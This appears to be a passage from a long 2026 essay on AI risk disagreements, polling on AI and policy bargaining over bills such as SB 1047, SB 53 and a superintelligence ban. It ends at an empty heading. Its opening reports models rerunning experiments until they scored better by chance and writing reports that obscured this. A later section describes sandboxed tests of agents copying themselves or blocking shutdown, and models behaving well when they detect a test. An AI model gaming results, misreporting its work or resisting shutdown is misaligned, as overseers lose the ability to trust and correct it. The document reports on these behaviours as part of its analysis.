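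GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after Epoch AI accounted for how much the method slowed training. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran almost identical experiments until they got better scores by chance, and their write-ups obscured this. Newer models that probably knew the human method from their training data also failed to match it, so a lack of ideas was not the only problem.

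This single task tests whether AI can replace a research team, but AI can speed up research well before it can replace one. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

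The two results are compatible if AI is much better at carrying out research than at directing it. Suppose coding and running experiments take half of a research team's time. If AI makes that half ten times faster, the team works about 1.8 times as fast. Even if that half took no time, the team's speed would only double, because people would still spend as long as before deciding what to try. AI still seems weak at this kind of judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

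Epoch AI could help settle the question by repeating its test with new human discoveries the models have not seen. If AI starts to match them, and progress inside the companies keeps accelerating without a comparable increase in staff or computing power, *AI 2027* will have been right about the most important point. If the acceleration levels off while people still make the main decisions, Narayanan and Kapoor's account will look better. Outsiders would need to see the evidence, however. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

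### Can people repair the failures?

Nobody can test recovery from extinction, so evidence has to come from smaller failures. Investigators could record how long each failure went unnoticed, how far it spread, and how much of the damage people undid. LeCun's case gets stronger if those figures improve as models become more capable, but if failures go unnoticed for longer and spread further each year, people should worry long before one becomes permanent.

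Developers can also test whether AI resists correction by giving agents a chance to copy themselves or block a shutdown in a sealed environment. A model's success is strong evidence that later failures may be hard to repair, but its failure is weaker evidence of safety, because it may not be capable enough yet or may behave well because it detects that it is being tested. Yampolskiy could therefore accept every reassuring result so far without changing his mind. For the tests to help settle their disagreement, he and LeCun would have to agree in advance how capable a model must be for such results to count.

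### Can defence keep up?

In cybersecurity, defenders have to repair flaws before open models catch up with the best closed ones. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put this gap at six or seven months. If the share of important systems still exposed after that time falls from one generation of models to the next, defence is keeping up.

Biological defenses need different tests, because waiting for an attack to show whether they work would be too dangerous. Governments could have testers order disguised fragments of dangerous DNA and count how many suppliers ship them. They could also run drills to see how quickly laboratories can detect an unfamiliar virus and produce a vaccine.

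Researchers could test LeCun's claim about personal assistants by exposing two groups to an AI that tries to mislead them, giving only one group an assistant that flags manipulation, and comparing what people believe a few weeks later. If the assistants stopped working whenever the attacking model was slightly better, they would offer little protection against a superintelligence.

### Is concentrated or dispersed control more dangerous?

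The answer depends partly on the other points of disagreement. Suppose each holder of a powerful model has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of using it to cause a catastrophe. The yearly risk is then about 0.1% with ten holders and 63% with 10,000. But if defences stop 999 out of 1,000 attempts, the risk with 10,000 holders falls to 0.1%. Someone who trusts the defences can therefore support wide access, while someone who doesn't will want very few holders, even if the two agree about how many people are dangerous.

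That calculation leaves out the danger that the ten holders will use their power against everyone else. Investigators could assess this danger by checking whether governments and companies with exclusive access spy on opponents, whether they submit to audits, and whether courts can stop them. They could also assess the danger of open models by counting the serious attacks that used them and estimating how many the attackers could have carried out without those models.

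Such evidence could narrow the disagreement without ending it. Two people might agree that wide access carries a 2% risk of a deadly pandemic and tight control a 2% risk of a lasting dictatorship. They would still have to decide which outcome is worse, which depends on how they weigh freedom against lives and whether they expect people to overthrow the dictatorship eventually.

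## What the public thinks and how wording changes it

Voters will have some say in choices like that one, and American voters are wary of AI. Between 24 and 28 September 2026, the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked 2,140 US adults about the pace of AI development in their country. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% said it was too fast and 8% too slow. Among Democrats, 76% said it was too fast, as did 54% of Republicans.

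Quinnipiac University asked Americans that month, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Thirty-eight percent were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, and 25% had little or no concern (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Many of the people who gave these pessimistic answers use AI, expect some good from it, and care more about other political issues, so the country is less uniformly pessimistic than it looks from these figures. Their answers also change a lot depending on the question.

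### What a middle answer does

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys of randomly chosen people. All five found more negative views of AI than positive ones. The size of each group depends partly on whether the survey offers a middle answer.

| Pollster | Question | Positive | In between | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | Does AI's growing use in daily life make you more excited or more concerned? | 9% | 37% | 52% |
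| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Will AI do more good or more harm in your day-to-day life? | 34% | Not an option | 53% |

The questions differ in other ways too, but many of Quinnipiac's optimists would probably have told Pew that they were equally excited and concerned. Leaving out the middle answer makes the public look more like two camps than it is. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, a majority of Americans called AI's current effect on society mixed, while 35% called it negative and 10% positive.

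Pew has asked its question since 2021, so its figures also show a trend. The share of people who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, after ChatGPT's release (Pew Research Center, 2026). It has stayed between 50% and 52% since, although AI has changed a great deal. People may have made up their minds early, but the question also can't detect a mild worry turning into a serious one, because someone who was already "more concerned" in 2023 has no stronger answer to give.

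AI experts are much more hopeful than the public about everyday life with AI. In Pew's 2025 comparison, 73% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the public. Among experts, 76% expected to benefit personally, compared with 24% of the public. Bao's comparison of scientists and the public also showed a large gap in the benefits they expected.

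Pollsters also have to keep their questions simple. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told 80,000 Hours that Pew would not use a term like "algorithmic bias" with the general public. She said that around a fifth of people answer "not sure" to some questions when given that option. Pollsters could hardly ask the public whether alignment research will keep pace with AI's capabilities, so general polls record people's feelings about AI much better than their views on the cruxes.

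### Holding two views at once

In a Quinnipiac poll of 1,397 adults in March 2026, 80% were concerned about AI and 35% were excited about it, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll finds Americans are increasingly opposed to data center construction* (2026). These shares add up to 115%, so at least 15% of the adults were both concerned and excited, which is more than two fifths of those who were excited.

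The same calculation works for other surveys. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), people judged separately whether using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes and whether it would have valuable ones. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* covers both the use and regulation of AI, and Ipsos' *Understanding Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) gives figures for people under 35 across 32 countries.

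| Survey | One view | Another view | Minimum who hold both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | Concerned about AI: 80% | Excited about AI: 35% | 15% |
| University of Wisconsin–Madison | Expect harmful surprises: 69.5% | Expect valuable surprises: 51.7% | 21% |
| Rutgers | Have used a major AI tool: 72% | Want strict regulation: 59% | 31% |
| Ipsos, under-35s | Nervous: 52% | Excited: 56% | 8% |

These are minimums, and the true overlaps could be much larger. The Rutgers researchers also reported one overlap directly, from a July and August 2026 survey of 5,154 adults who volunteered online, weighted to match the population. Half of all adults said they were worried about AI, as did 48% of those who used it every day. Since daily users made up 27% of the sample, about 51% of everyone else must have been worried. Daily users were therefore almost as likely to worry about AI as other adults.

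Many people who are hopeful about AI also want more regulation. In a summer 2026 survey of 1,320 adults by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Among those who expected AI to have a very positive impact on the country, 43% agreed, according to ScienceBlog's *Most Americans think AI will make their lives worse*.

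Worry about jobs and worry about extinction probably also overlap heavily. In June 2026, 71% of Pew's respondents expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. Quinnipiac found that 73% worry about human survival, which implies that at least 44% of adults hold both views. This estimate is rough because it combines two surveys taken three months apart.

In other countries people are often more positive. According to Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), excitement and nervousness are almost equally common across 32 countries, and people often feel both. Excitement is more common in Asia and Latin America, and nervousness in Europe and North America. A Gallup study found that more adults felt positive than negative about AI in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, 2026).

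Gallup also found that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future. It called this the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). The Rutgers figures suggest that using AI doesn't make people afraid of it, at least for Americans, since daily users there are no more worried than anyone else. Something else about rich countries, such as how much people trust their governments or what they have to lose, may explain the pattern better.

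### From 73% to 27%

Three questions that Americans answered in 2026 show how much the wording matters when pollsters ask about extinction.

| Pollster | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September | They are concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% |
| YouGov, March | They are concerned that a technology will cause the end of the human race | 41% |
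| The Argument, May–June | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |

The 41% comes from YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*. The figure is surprisingly low, because anyone worried that AI will end humanity should also worry that some technology will, and people worried about nuclear or biological weapons should add to the total.

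Undecided respondents account for only a little of the gap. About 14% of YouGov's respondents chose neither side, compared with 2% of Quinnipiac's. Excluding them, 48% were concerned in YouGov's survey and 74% in Quinnipiac's, which narrows the gap from 32 points to about 27.

Timing may matter more. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between the two surveys, and by late September the heads of the leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown. But in YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, also from September, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity, both well below Quinnipiac's figure for all adults.

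The wording probably explains much of the remaining difference. "Could potentially threaten" is hedged twice, and a threat to survival is milder than the end of the human race. A cautious person can easily be "somewhat concerned" about such a threat without expecting it to happen.

The Argument, an American magazine, asked 3,008 registered voters a stricter question. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10%, or an AI researcher who gives the field's median answer of 5%, can truthfully tell Quinnipiac that they are very concerned and tell The Argument that extinction is unlikely. Quinnipiac's 73% is therefore a better guide to how many people take the danger seriously, and The Argument's 27% to how many expect extinction, though neither figure shows what probability people have in mind.

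### Concern and priority

The Argument also asked voters to name their two most important issues. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports that 6% named AI. A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction but did not name it as one of their top two issues.

If 27% of voters thought extinction was likely and 25% thought so without making AI a top issue, only about 2% both expected extinction and made AI a top issue. That is roughly 7% of the voters who expected extinction (2 out of 27), compared with 5% of everyone else (4 out of 73). Rounding makes both percentages rough, but expecting AI to end humanity seems to have had little effect on whether voters made it a priority.

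Jain's title goes too far in saying that these voters "don't care". A voter who worries most about rent and health care may rank AI third. Others may think politicians can't do anything about AI, or may call extinction "likely" in a survey without having thought much about it. The poll also took place before the Hugging Face attack and before data centres became a prominent issue in the autumn's election campaigns.

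An open question about people's main worry can hide their other fears, as in UCL's survey of researchers. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota whose biggest worry about AI is job losses, including his own. He might well be concerned about human survival too if a pollster mentioned it. Asking about a specific risk can reveal worries people would not have thought to mention, but it can also produce opinions they did not have before they were asked.

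The public's knowledge of AI gives some reason to suspect the latter. The Rutgers researchers asked people whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, and the average score was 48%, about the same as guessing. Daily users averaged 49%, though 82% of them said they understood the basics.

### Slowing down, pausing and stopping

People answer more consistently when asked about the pace of AI. The Associated Press and NORC found that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports 63%, with another 16% unsure, and YouGov (2026) found 71% in May. The share who thought it was too slow was 8% in the AP-NORC poll and 2% in the other two.

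Thinking that AI is moving too fast is different from wanting somebody to slow it down. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that in 2023, 49% of respondents said AI was developing too fast and 30% thought the pace was fine. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute ran another poll that year, in which 72% preferred slowing AI down and 8% preferred speeding it up. The institute's question apparently made people choose a direction, so the 72% may include people who had no complaint about the pace but preferred caution.

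The options a poll offers matter even more when the question is about stopping. Quinnipiac gave people four options for what American AI companies should do. Slowing down got 47%, and "Stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated" got 30%. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a poll of 1,509 adults from the year before, which had no option to slow down. Verasight told respondents that some experts had proposed a "temporary pause" in work on AI that would do most tasks better than people. The pause would last until there were stronger regulations. The idea was favoured by 67% and opposed by 16%, and 17% were not sure.

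Suppose opinion was the same in both years, and the 30% who want to stop would all accept a temporary pause. The other 37 points of the 67% support for a pause would then have to come from other people. If they all came from people who prefer to slow down, nearly four fifths of that group would accept a pause when it is the only proposal on offer. This would be consistent, since a pause might be their second choice. A campaigner who cites the 67% and an opponent who cites the 30% would give very different impressions of the same public.

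Verasight may also have raised support by mentioning only experts who favour a pause, and by using the word "temporary", which makes the proposal sound less drastic. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for such limits, found that just under two thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until safety is proven, and nearly three quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. Its result for a pause is close to Verasight's, so there is little sign that the institute's own views distorted it. None of these questions was about a permanent ban like the one in Sanders and Casar's bill.

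Asking people to choose between goals also changes the results. About 80% of the adults in the Associated Press and NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half said the same of promoting innovation. They rated each goal separately, so at least 30% must have wanted both. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 81% said safety was more important than staying at the forefront of innovation, and 14% said the reverse, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026). Many of the 81% presumably value innovation too but would give up some of it for safety.

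Most of these questions are vague about what society would give up by being cautious. People might answer differently if they had to choose between a year's delay in AI development and a new cancer drug, or if the pollster said that China would continue developing AI regardless.

### Are the parties becoming the two camps?

Americans may yet split into two camps by political party. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending humanity. Three years later, 61% of liberals were concerned, while the figure for conservatives had barely changed, at 44%. Rutgers found a similar divergence in confidence that AI will act in the public interest. From late 2024 to August 2026, confidence fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans.

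Overall confidence in AI barely moved in the Rutgers survey because changes among Republicans and Democrats nearly cancelled out. These changes may have more to do with the Trump administration's support for AI than with AI itself. If so, they could reverse under another president.

Democrats and Republicans still want much the same from government. In the Rutgers survey, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans supported strict regulation, a gap of five points compared with twelve on confidence. In the Associated Press and NORC poll, 39% of respondents trusted neither party on AI, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% trusted the Republicans more.

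### Which messages move people

In *From catastrophic to concrete*, the Centre for Future Generations, the Seismic Foundation and Blue State argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure for AI rules. They suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect extinction with their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 respondents and concluded that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. Messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group.

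The three organisations are advocates looking for an effective message, which gives them a reason to test carefully but also an interest in finding one. Their executive summary ranks the themes without giving effect sizes, so a reader can't tell whether the jobs theme beat the extinction theme by two points or twenty. The sample would also be small for detecting modest differences if each person saw only one message. With five messages, for example, each group would have about 213 people, and the margin of error on the difference between two groups would be nearly 10 percentage points. For a demographic that made up a quarter of each group, it would be about 19 points.

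The ranking is plausible, since The Argument's poll also suggests that expecting extinction does little to make AI a political priority. But a theme can do badly because of how its message is worded. A vague warning about the end of humanity might lose to a vivid story about a child and a chatbot, even if a vivid account of the Hugging Face attack would have beaten both.

Hoes and Gilardi ran their experiments independently of these campaigners, but they measured a different effect. Reading headlines about extinction made people rate AI as somewhat more capable of causing a catastrophe, which does not show that anyone became more willing to call a legislator.

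The strategy in *From catastrophic to concrete* also depends on campaigns about everyday harms making AI a bigger political issue, and on voters then demanding structural measures against its risks. The three organisations expect both, but someone who is angry about losing a job may instead demand retraining or a tax on automation, neither of which would stop an AI from escaping its makers' control. An independent experiment could randomly give people a message about jobs, one about extinction or an unrelated text, and check some weeks later whether they had contacted a legislator and which laws they had asked for.

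## How the framing affects policy bargaining

Legislators hear from voters about lost jobs, fraud and extinction, but they have to vote yes or no on each bill. Groups with different worries can agree on a bill more easily if they treat AI policy as several questions instead of one.

If everyone treats AI policy as a single question about speed, with answers from 0 (stop) to 100 (as fast as possible), each step towards one end is a step away from the other. A group that wants 20 then has nothing to offer a group that wants 80. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that if voters prefer points closer to their own favourite, the middle voter's favourite beats every alternative in a majority vote. So if the middle legislator wants 55, the legislature ends up at 55. Groups at either end can do better only by changing that legislator's mind or winning more seats.

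When AI policy is treated as separate questions, a group can concede on issues it cares little about in return for votes on issues it cares a lot about. Political scientists call this logrolling. For instance, legislators who mainly want safety tests could vote for faster data centre permits if those who want the permits also voted for the tests.

### Three groups and three measures

In this invented example, a legislature has 100 members and a bill needs 51 votes. Safety (32 members) fears losing control of AI, Rights (30) wants to protect people from systems already in use, and Growth (38) wants AI's benefits sooner. Safety proposes outside tests before a company releases a frontier model. Rights proposes that anyone refused a loan, job or benefit by software can have a person review the decision. Growth proposes faster permits for data centres.

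The table shows what each member of a group gains or loses if a measure becomes law. Safety and Rights mildly dislike each other's measures because both measures would need the same inspectors.

| Measure | Safety (32) | Rights (30) | Growth (38) | Votes for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | +5 | −1 | −2 | 32 | Fails |
| Reviews | −1 | +5 | −2 | 30 | Fails |
| Permits | −2 | −2 | +5 | 38 | Fails |
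| Tests and reviews | +4 | +4 | −4 | 62 | Passes |
| Tests and permits | +3 | −3 | +3 | 70 | Passes |
| Reviews and permits | −3 | +3 | +3 | 68 | Passes |
| All three | +2 | +2 | +1 | 100 | Passes |

None of the three measures passes alone, but any package of two or more does. Each package of two leaves somebody worse off than having no law, while the package of all three benefits everyone.

Now suppose that journalists and campaigners read each vote as for or against AI. Tests and reviews count as against it, permits count as for it, and members who back anything from the wrong side lose 4 points with their own supporters. Every package that includes permits then fails. Members of Safety, for example, would go from +2 to −2 on the package of all three. The only deal left is tests and reviews, since both count as against AI. It passes by 62 to 38, but if a president who agrees with Growth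 vetoes it, 62 votes are five short of the two thirds needed to override. Nothing then becomes law, although all 100 members would have gained from the full package.

The labels also mislead people who read the voting record. The legislature seems to favour AI when it rejects the tests by 68 to 32, but to oppose AI when it rejects the permits by 62 to 38.

Logrolling can also do harm. If each group gained only 3 from its own measure and lost 2 from each of the others, any two groups could still gain a point each by trading. But if every pair traded and all three measures passed, everyone would lose a point. William Riker and Steven Brams described this paradox in 1973. People outside the legislature, such as those who live beside a new data centre, may lose even when all the legislators gain. Some deals are also hard to enforce. California's constitution limits each bill to one subject, so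 a group there may have to vote for another group's bill first and trust that group to return the favour.

### Agreeing on a law but not on the reasons

In a trade, groups accept measures they dislike, but sometimes they want the same measure for different reasons, as Carla and Dev did when both supported outside audits. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) proposed that researchers focused on near-term risks and those focused on long-term risks should look for such measures. They borrowed the term "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, where judges can agree on a ruling without settling the theory behind it. Such agreements suit cases where people need to act soon and are unlikely to resolve their deeper disagreement in time.

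Stix and Maas's best precedent is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whose supporters came from rival religions and philosophies. For AI, they suggest rules on military uses, protection against disinformation, norms for publishing research that people could misuse, and limits on tools that let authorities shape what citizens see and think. One researcher might support those limits because surveillance harms people now, and another because a future government could use such tools to make its values permanent.

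American politicians already make agreements of this kind. In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to halt construction of AI data centres. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, published by Sanders' office, Sanders talks about humanity's future, while Ocasio-Cortez cites surveillance, deepfakes and electricity bills. Sanders also gives both kinds of reason himself in *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, where he lists jobs, equality, human connection and democracy before adding "maybe the human race".

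Stix and Maas acknowledge that an agreement can break when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out how far it extends. If Carla and Dev got their audit law but the new agency could afford only ten audits a year, the law would give officials no common purpose for deciding whether to audit frontier models or lending tools.

An early agreement can also end a conversation that would have led both groups to a better policy. In their view, the worst outcome is an agreement on words such as "responsible AI development", which hides the disagreement without requiring anybody to do anything. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence partly shares this weakness, because its signatories already disagree about its demands.

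Stix and Maas also use history to argue that united experts have more influence. Biologists meeting at Asilomar, California, in 1975 agreed on standards for research that combines DNA from different organisms. Scientists who opposed missile defences helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting such systems. But nanotechnologists split publicly in 2003 over what their field could achieve. These cases are better evidence for cooperation than for agreement without shared reasons. The opponents of missile defence largely shared a theory of nuclear deterrence, and that theory was much of what they taught policymakers.

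### Three narratives about AI

Oldenburg and Papyshev, in *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), argue that popular accounts of AI narrow the policies governments consider. They compare three texts, one for each of three narratives:

| Narrative | Text | What happens without a change of course | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Superintelligence disempowers or kills humanity | A global "off switch" |
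| Accelerationism | *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by Andreessen | Fear and regulation bring stagnation | Free markets and more technology |
| Critical AI scholarship | *Research Philosophy*, by DAIR | AI deepens existing inequality | Control by the communities it affects, including the right to refuse it |

Oldenburg and Papyshev compared three texts by what future each describes, who wins and loses, what part science plays, and how much people can still change. They conclude that all three present the future as fixed unless people adopt the writer's own remedy. In their view, this pushes debate towards extremes, with one group wanting central control, another rejecting regulation, and some critical scholars regarding reform as futile. They prefer rules that governments adjust as they observe AI's effects.

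Oldenburg and Papyshev also see traces of these narratives in policy. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to report to the government if a training run used more than 10²⁶ operations. They take this threshold as a sign that officials equated scale with danger. President Trump's 2025 order included language about keeping America's lead, which they connect with accelerationism.

This is an interpretation of documents and does not measure an effect on laws. Officials might have chosen a computing threshold only because computing is easy to count. Oldenburg and Papyshev say they don't know how the ideas reach policymakers, and suggest interviews to find out. Three manifestos are also a poor guide to how their writers bargain, since people write manifestos to state a position without compromises.

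The charge of fatalism seems too strong as well. DAIR's claim that AI will entrench inequality unless people resist is no more fatalistic than a doctor's warning that a patient will die without an operation. Their own account of Britain's AI Security Institute also counts against the idea that narratives crowd each other out, because the institute studies both loss of control and more immediate harms.

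### California's two bills

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener to regulate frontier AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, but in September 2025 he signed SB 53, another frontier AI bill by Wiener.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Over 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million |
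| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down | No such duty |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Deadline for reporting safety incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

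For a model that cost $100 million in computing, the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. Both bills protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster to help universities and small companies. This is a modest package like the one in the invented legislature, with something for both people who want safety and people who want wider access.

The division into two camps explains some of the positions taken on SB 1047. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, and Andreessen's firm and LeCun opposed it. But the actors' union SAG-AFTRA also supported it, as did Musk, who owned an AI company. OpenAI opposed it, although Altman had signed the statement on extinction risk. The company said the federal government should make such rules, which is an objection about who regulates AI rather than how dangerous it is. Supporters of open models feared developers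 would be held responsible for what others did with published weights. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

Newsom's veto message doesn't fit the division between optimists and pessimists. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models, which could give people "a false sense of security", and that it didn't account for whether a system was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data. Someone who prioritizes present harms could make much the same objections. He had also signed 17 other bills on generative AI in the previous month, so the veto alone would wrongly suggest that he opposed AI regulation.

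After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Its leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047. The group's June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, and Wiener built SB 53 largely around these ideas. Anthropic endorsed the new bill. Some industry groups still opposed it, but Meta, which had fought SB 1047, called the signed law a positive step. Meta's beliefs about extinction probably hadn't changed much in a year, but SB 53 required far less of the company than SB 1047 would have.

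### Who gets to regulate

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Lawyers call this preemption. Supporters, including many technology companies and investors, said fifty sets of rules would burden developers and help China. Opponents included 40 state attorneys general from both parties, 17 Republican governors, Bannon, child-safety groups and Amodei. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision from the bill.

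Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, wanted to protect children and her state's musicians, whose voices AI can copy. She and Senator Ted Cruz, who led the push for preemption, agreed to shorten the ban to five years and exempt some laws on those subjects. A day later she withdrew, saying the exemptions were too weak, and support for the ban collapsed. Even Cruz voted to remove it, so the 99 votes don't show that 99 senators wanted states to regulate AI.

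The opponents had very different views on how dangerous AI is, but they all wanted states to remain free to act until Congress acted. Ranking them by how optimistic they were about AI would not show this agreement.

The alliance was hard to keep together. In December 2025 Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A Senate bill to deny the order any funding had eleven sponsors, ten Democrats and Sanders, according to BillTrack50. Republicans who had voted against a ban in July may have been less willing to sponsor a bill against their own president, whatever they thought of state laws, so their absence from the list doesn't show how they would have voted.

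The fight continued in 2026, when Amodei again took the states' side and Newsom signed an order to speed up a California law on independent oversight of AI companies. Blackburn had joined a bill on advanced AI by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal. According to PolicyRisk, it would bar developers from deploying systems that don't comply with its rules and fine violators at least $1 million a day. The bill counts open releases as deployment, so it could unite accelerationists against it with people who support open models because they distrust large companies.

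The other side is also mixed. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz’s AI Framework* includes Andreessen's firm, Meta and Microsoft, but also Carnegie Mellon University and the Coalition for Health AI. These organisations supported his framework and a related bill that would let companies apply for waivers from federal rules. That support alone doesn't show that each organisation wanted preemption.

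### The bill to ban superintelligence

Sanders and Casar's bill looks like the clearest case of a debate split into two camps. The Daily Wire presented it as a sign of a growing divide between people who see AI as the future and people who fear it could threaten humanity. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) said Sanders was siding with the "doomers", but noted that the dispute did not divide neatly along left-right lines.

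The bill combines several measures. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would permanently ban superintelligence, pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department had written rules, and send violators to prison for up to 20 years. It would also commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban.

People who oppose one part of an AI bill often support another. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told the Senate in 2023 that America needed an AI agency. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, still wants one and thinks a pause of several years might be necessary. But he opposes the Sanders-Casar bill because its ban is permanent and unilateral, and because he thinks it neglects the risks AI poses now. He prefers wording by Aguirre, which would let companies build more powerful systems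 once they had shown an independent authority that they could control them. In a vote on the whole bill, Marcus would be on the same side as ITIF (2026), a technology think tank that calls banning advances in AI "a profound mistake".

The Alliance for Secure AI also did not endorse the proposed ban. In Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the group's head, Brendan Steinhauser, credits the sponsors but calls for "a more measured approach". Two months later the Alliance joined the lawsuit seeking a court order to stop five companies from developing new models, so it evidently doesn't oppose strong measures as such.

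AI company employees did endorse the bill. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". The sponsors also cited promises by OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic that each would halt or delay development if its safeguards fell short (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*).

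Both sides value medical breakthroughs from AI. ITIF warns that a ban would deprive people of them, and Casar told reporters that he was excited about them. The two sides disagree about whether those breakthroughs require the systems the bill would forbid.

The bill's definitions make this hard to settle. The summary's first test for superintelligence is whether a system can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which is close to the usual definition of AGI. On the day Sanders and Casar announced the bill, OpenAI released Astra, which Brockman said might qualify as AGI. The bill also forbids any system with one of six "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that one trait is the capacity to automate AI research, which the sponsors say current models have. A person could support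 a ban on future superintelligence but oppose this bill because it seems to outlaw systems in use today.

Sanders's alliance with Bannon has similar limits. On 15 September, both spoke at the Future of Life Institute's Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, where they attacked the power of technology companies and called for tougher rules. Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, reports that Sanders wanted a treaty with China to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party.

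Bannon and Sanders could make a trade. The bill lists export controls as one way to prevent superintelligence abroad, which should appeal to Bannon, and a treaty with inspections would give Sanders the pause he wants. But China would be less likely to sign the treaty while America was trying to cut off its chips, so a deal that satisfies both men could prevent the treaty.

The sponsors can also propose parts of their package separately. Fortune thought the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. By November, Reason reports, Casar was proposing a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone and thought some Republicans might support it. Other members had proposed less from the start. The Stop Rogue AI Act, by the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler, would ask a federal agency for voluntary guidelines on deploying AI agents, according to Common Dreams.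 Steptoe (2026), a law firm that tracks AI legislation, lists narrower bills with sponsors from both parties, such as one that would make federal officials disclose AI-generated content in their publications.

As these bills show, legislators can win votes across parties by adding something another group wants or removing something it dislikes. Removing provisions is easier, but a bill reduced to a voluntary guideline offers little to someone who expects superintelligence in a few years.

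### The Manchester Compact

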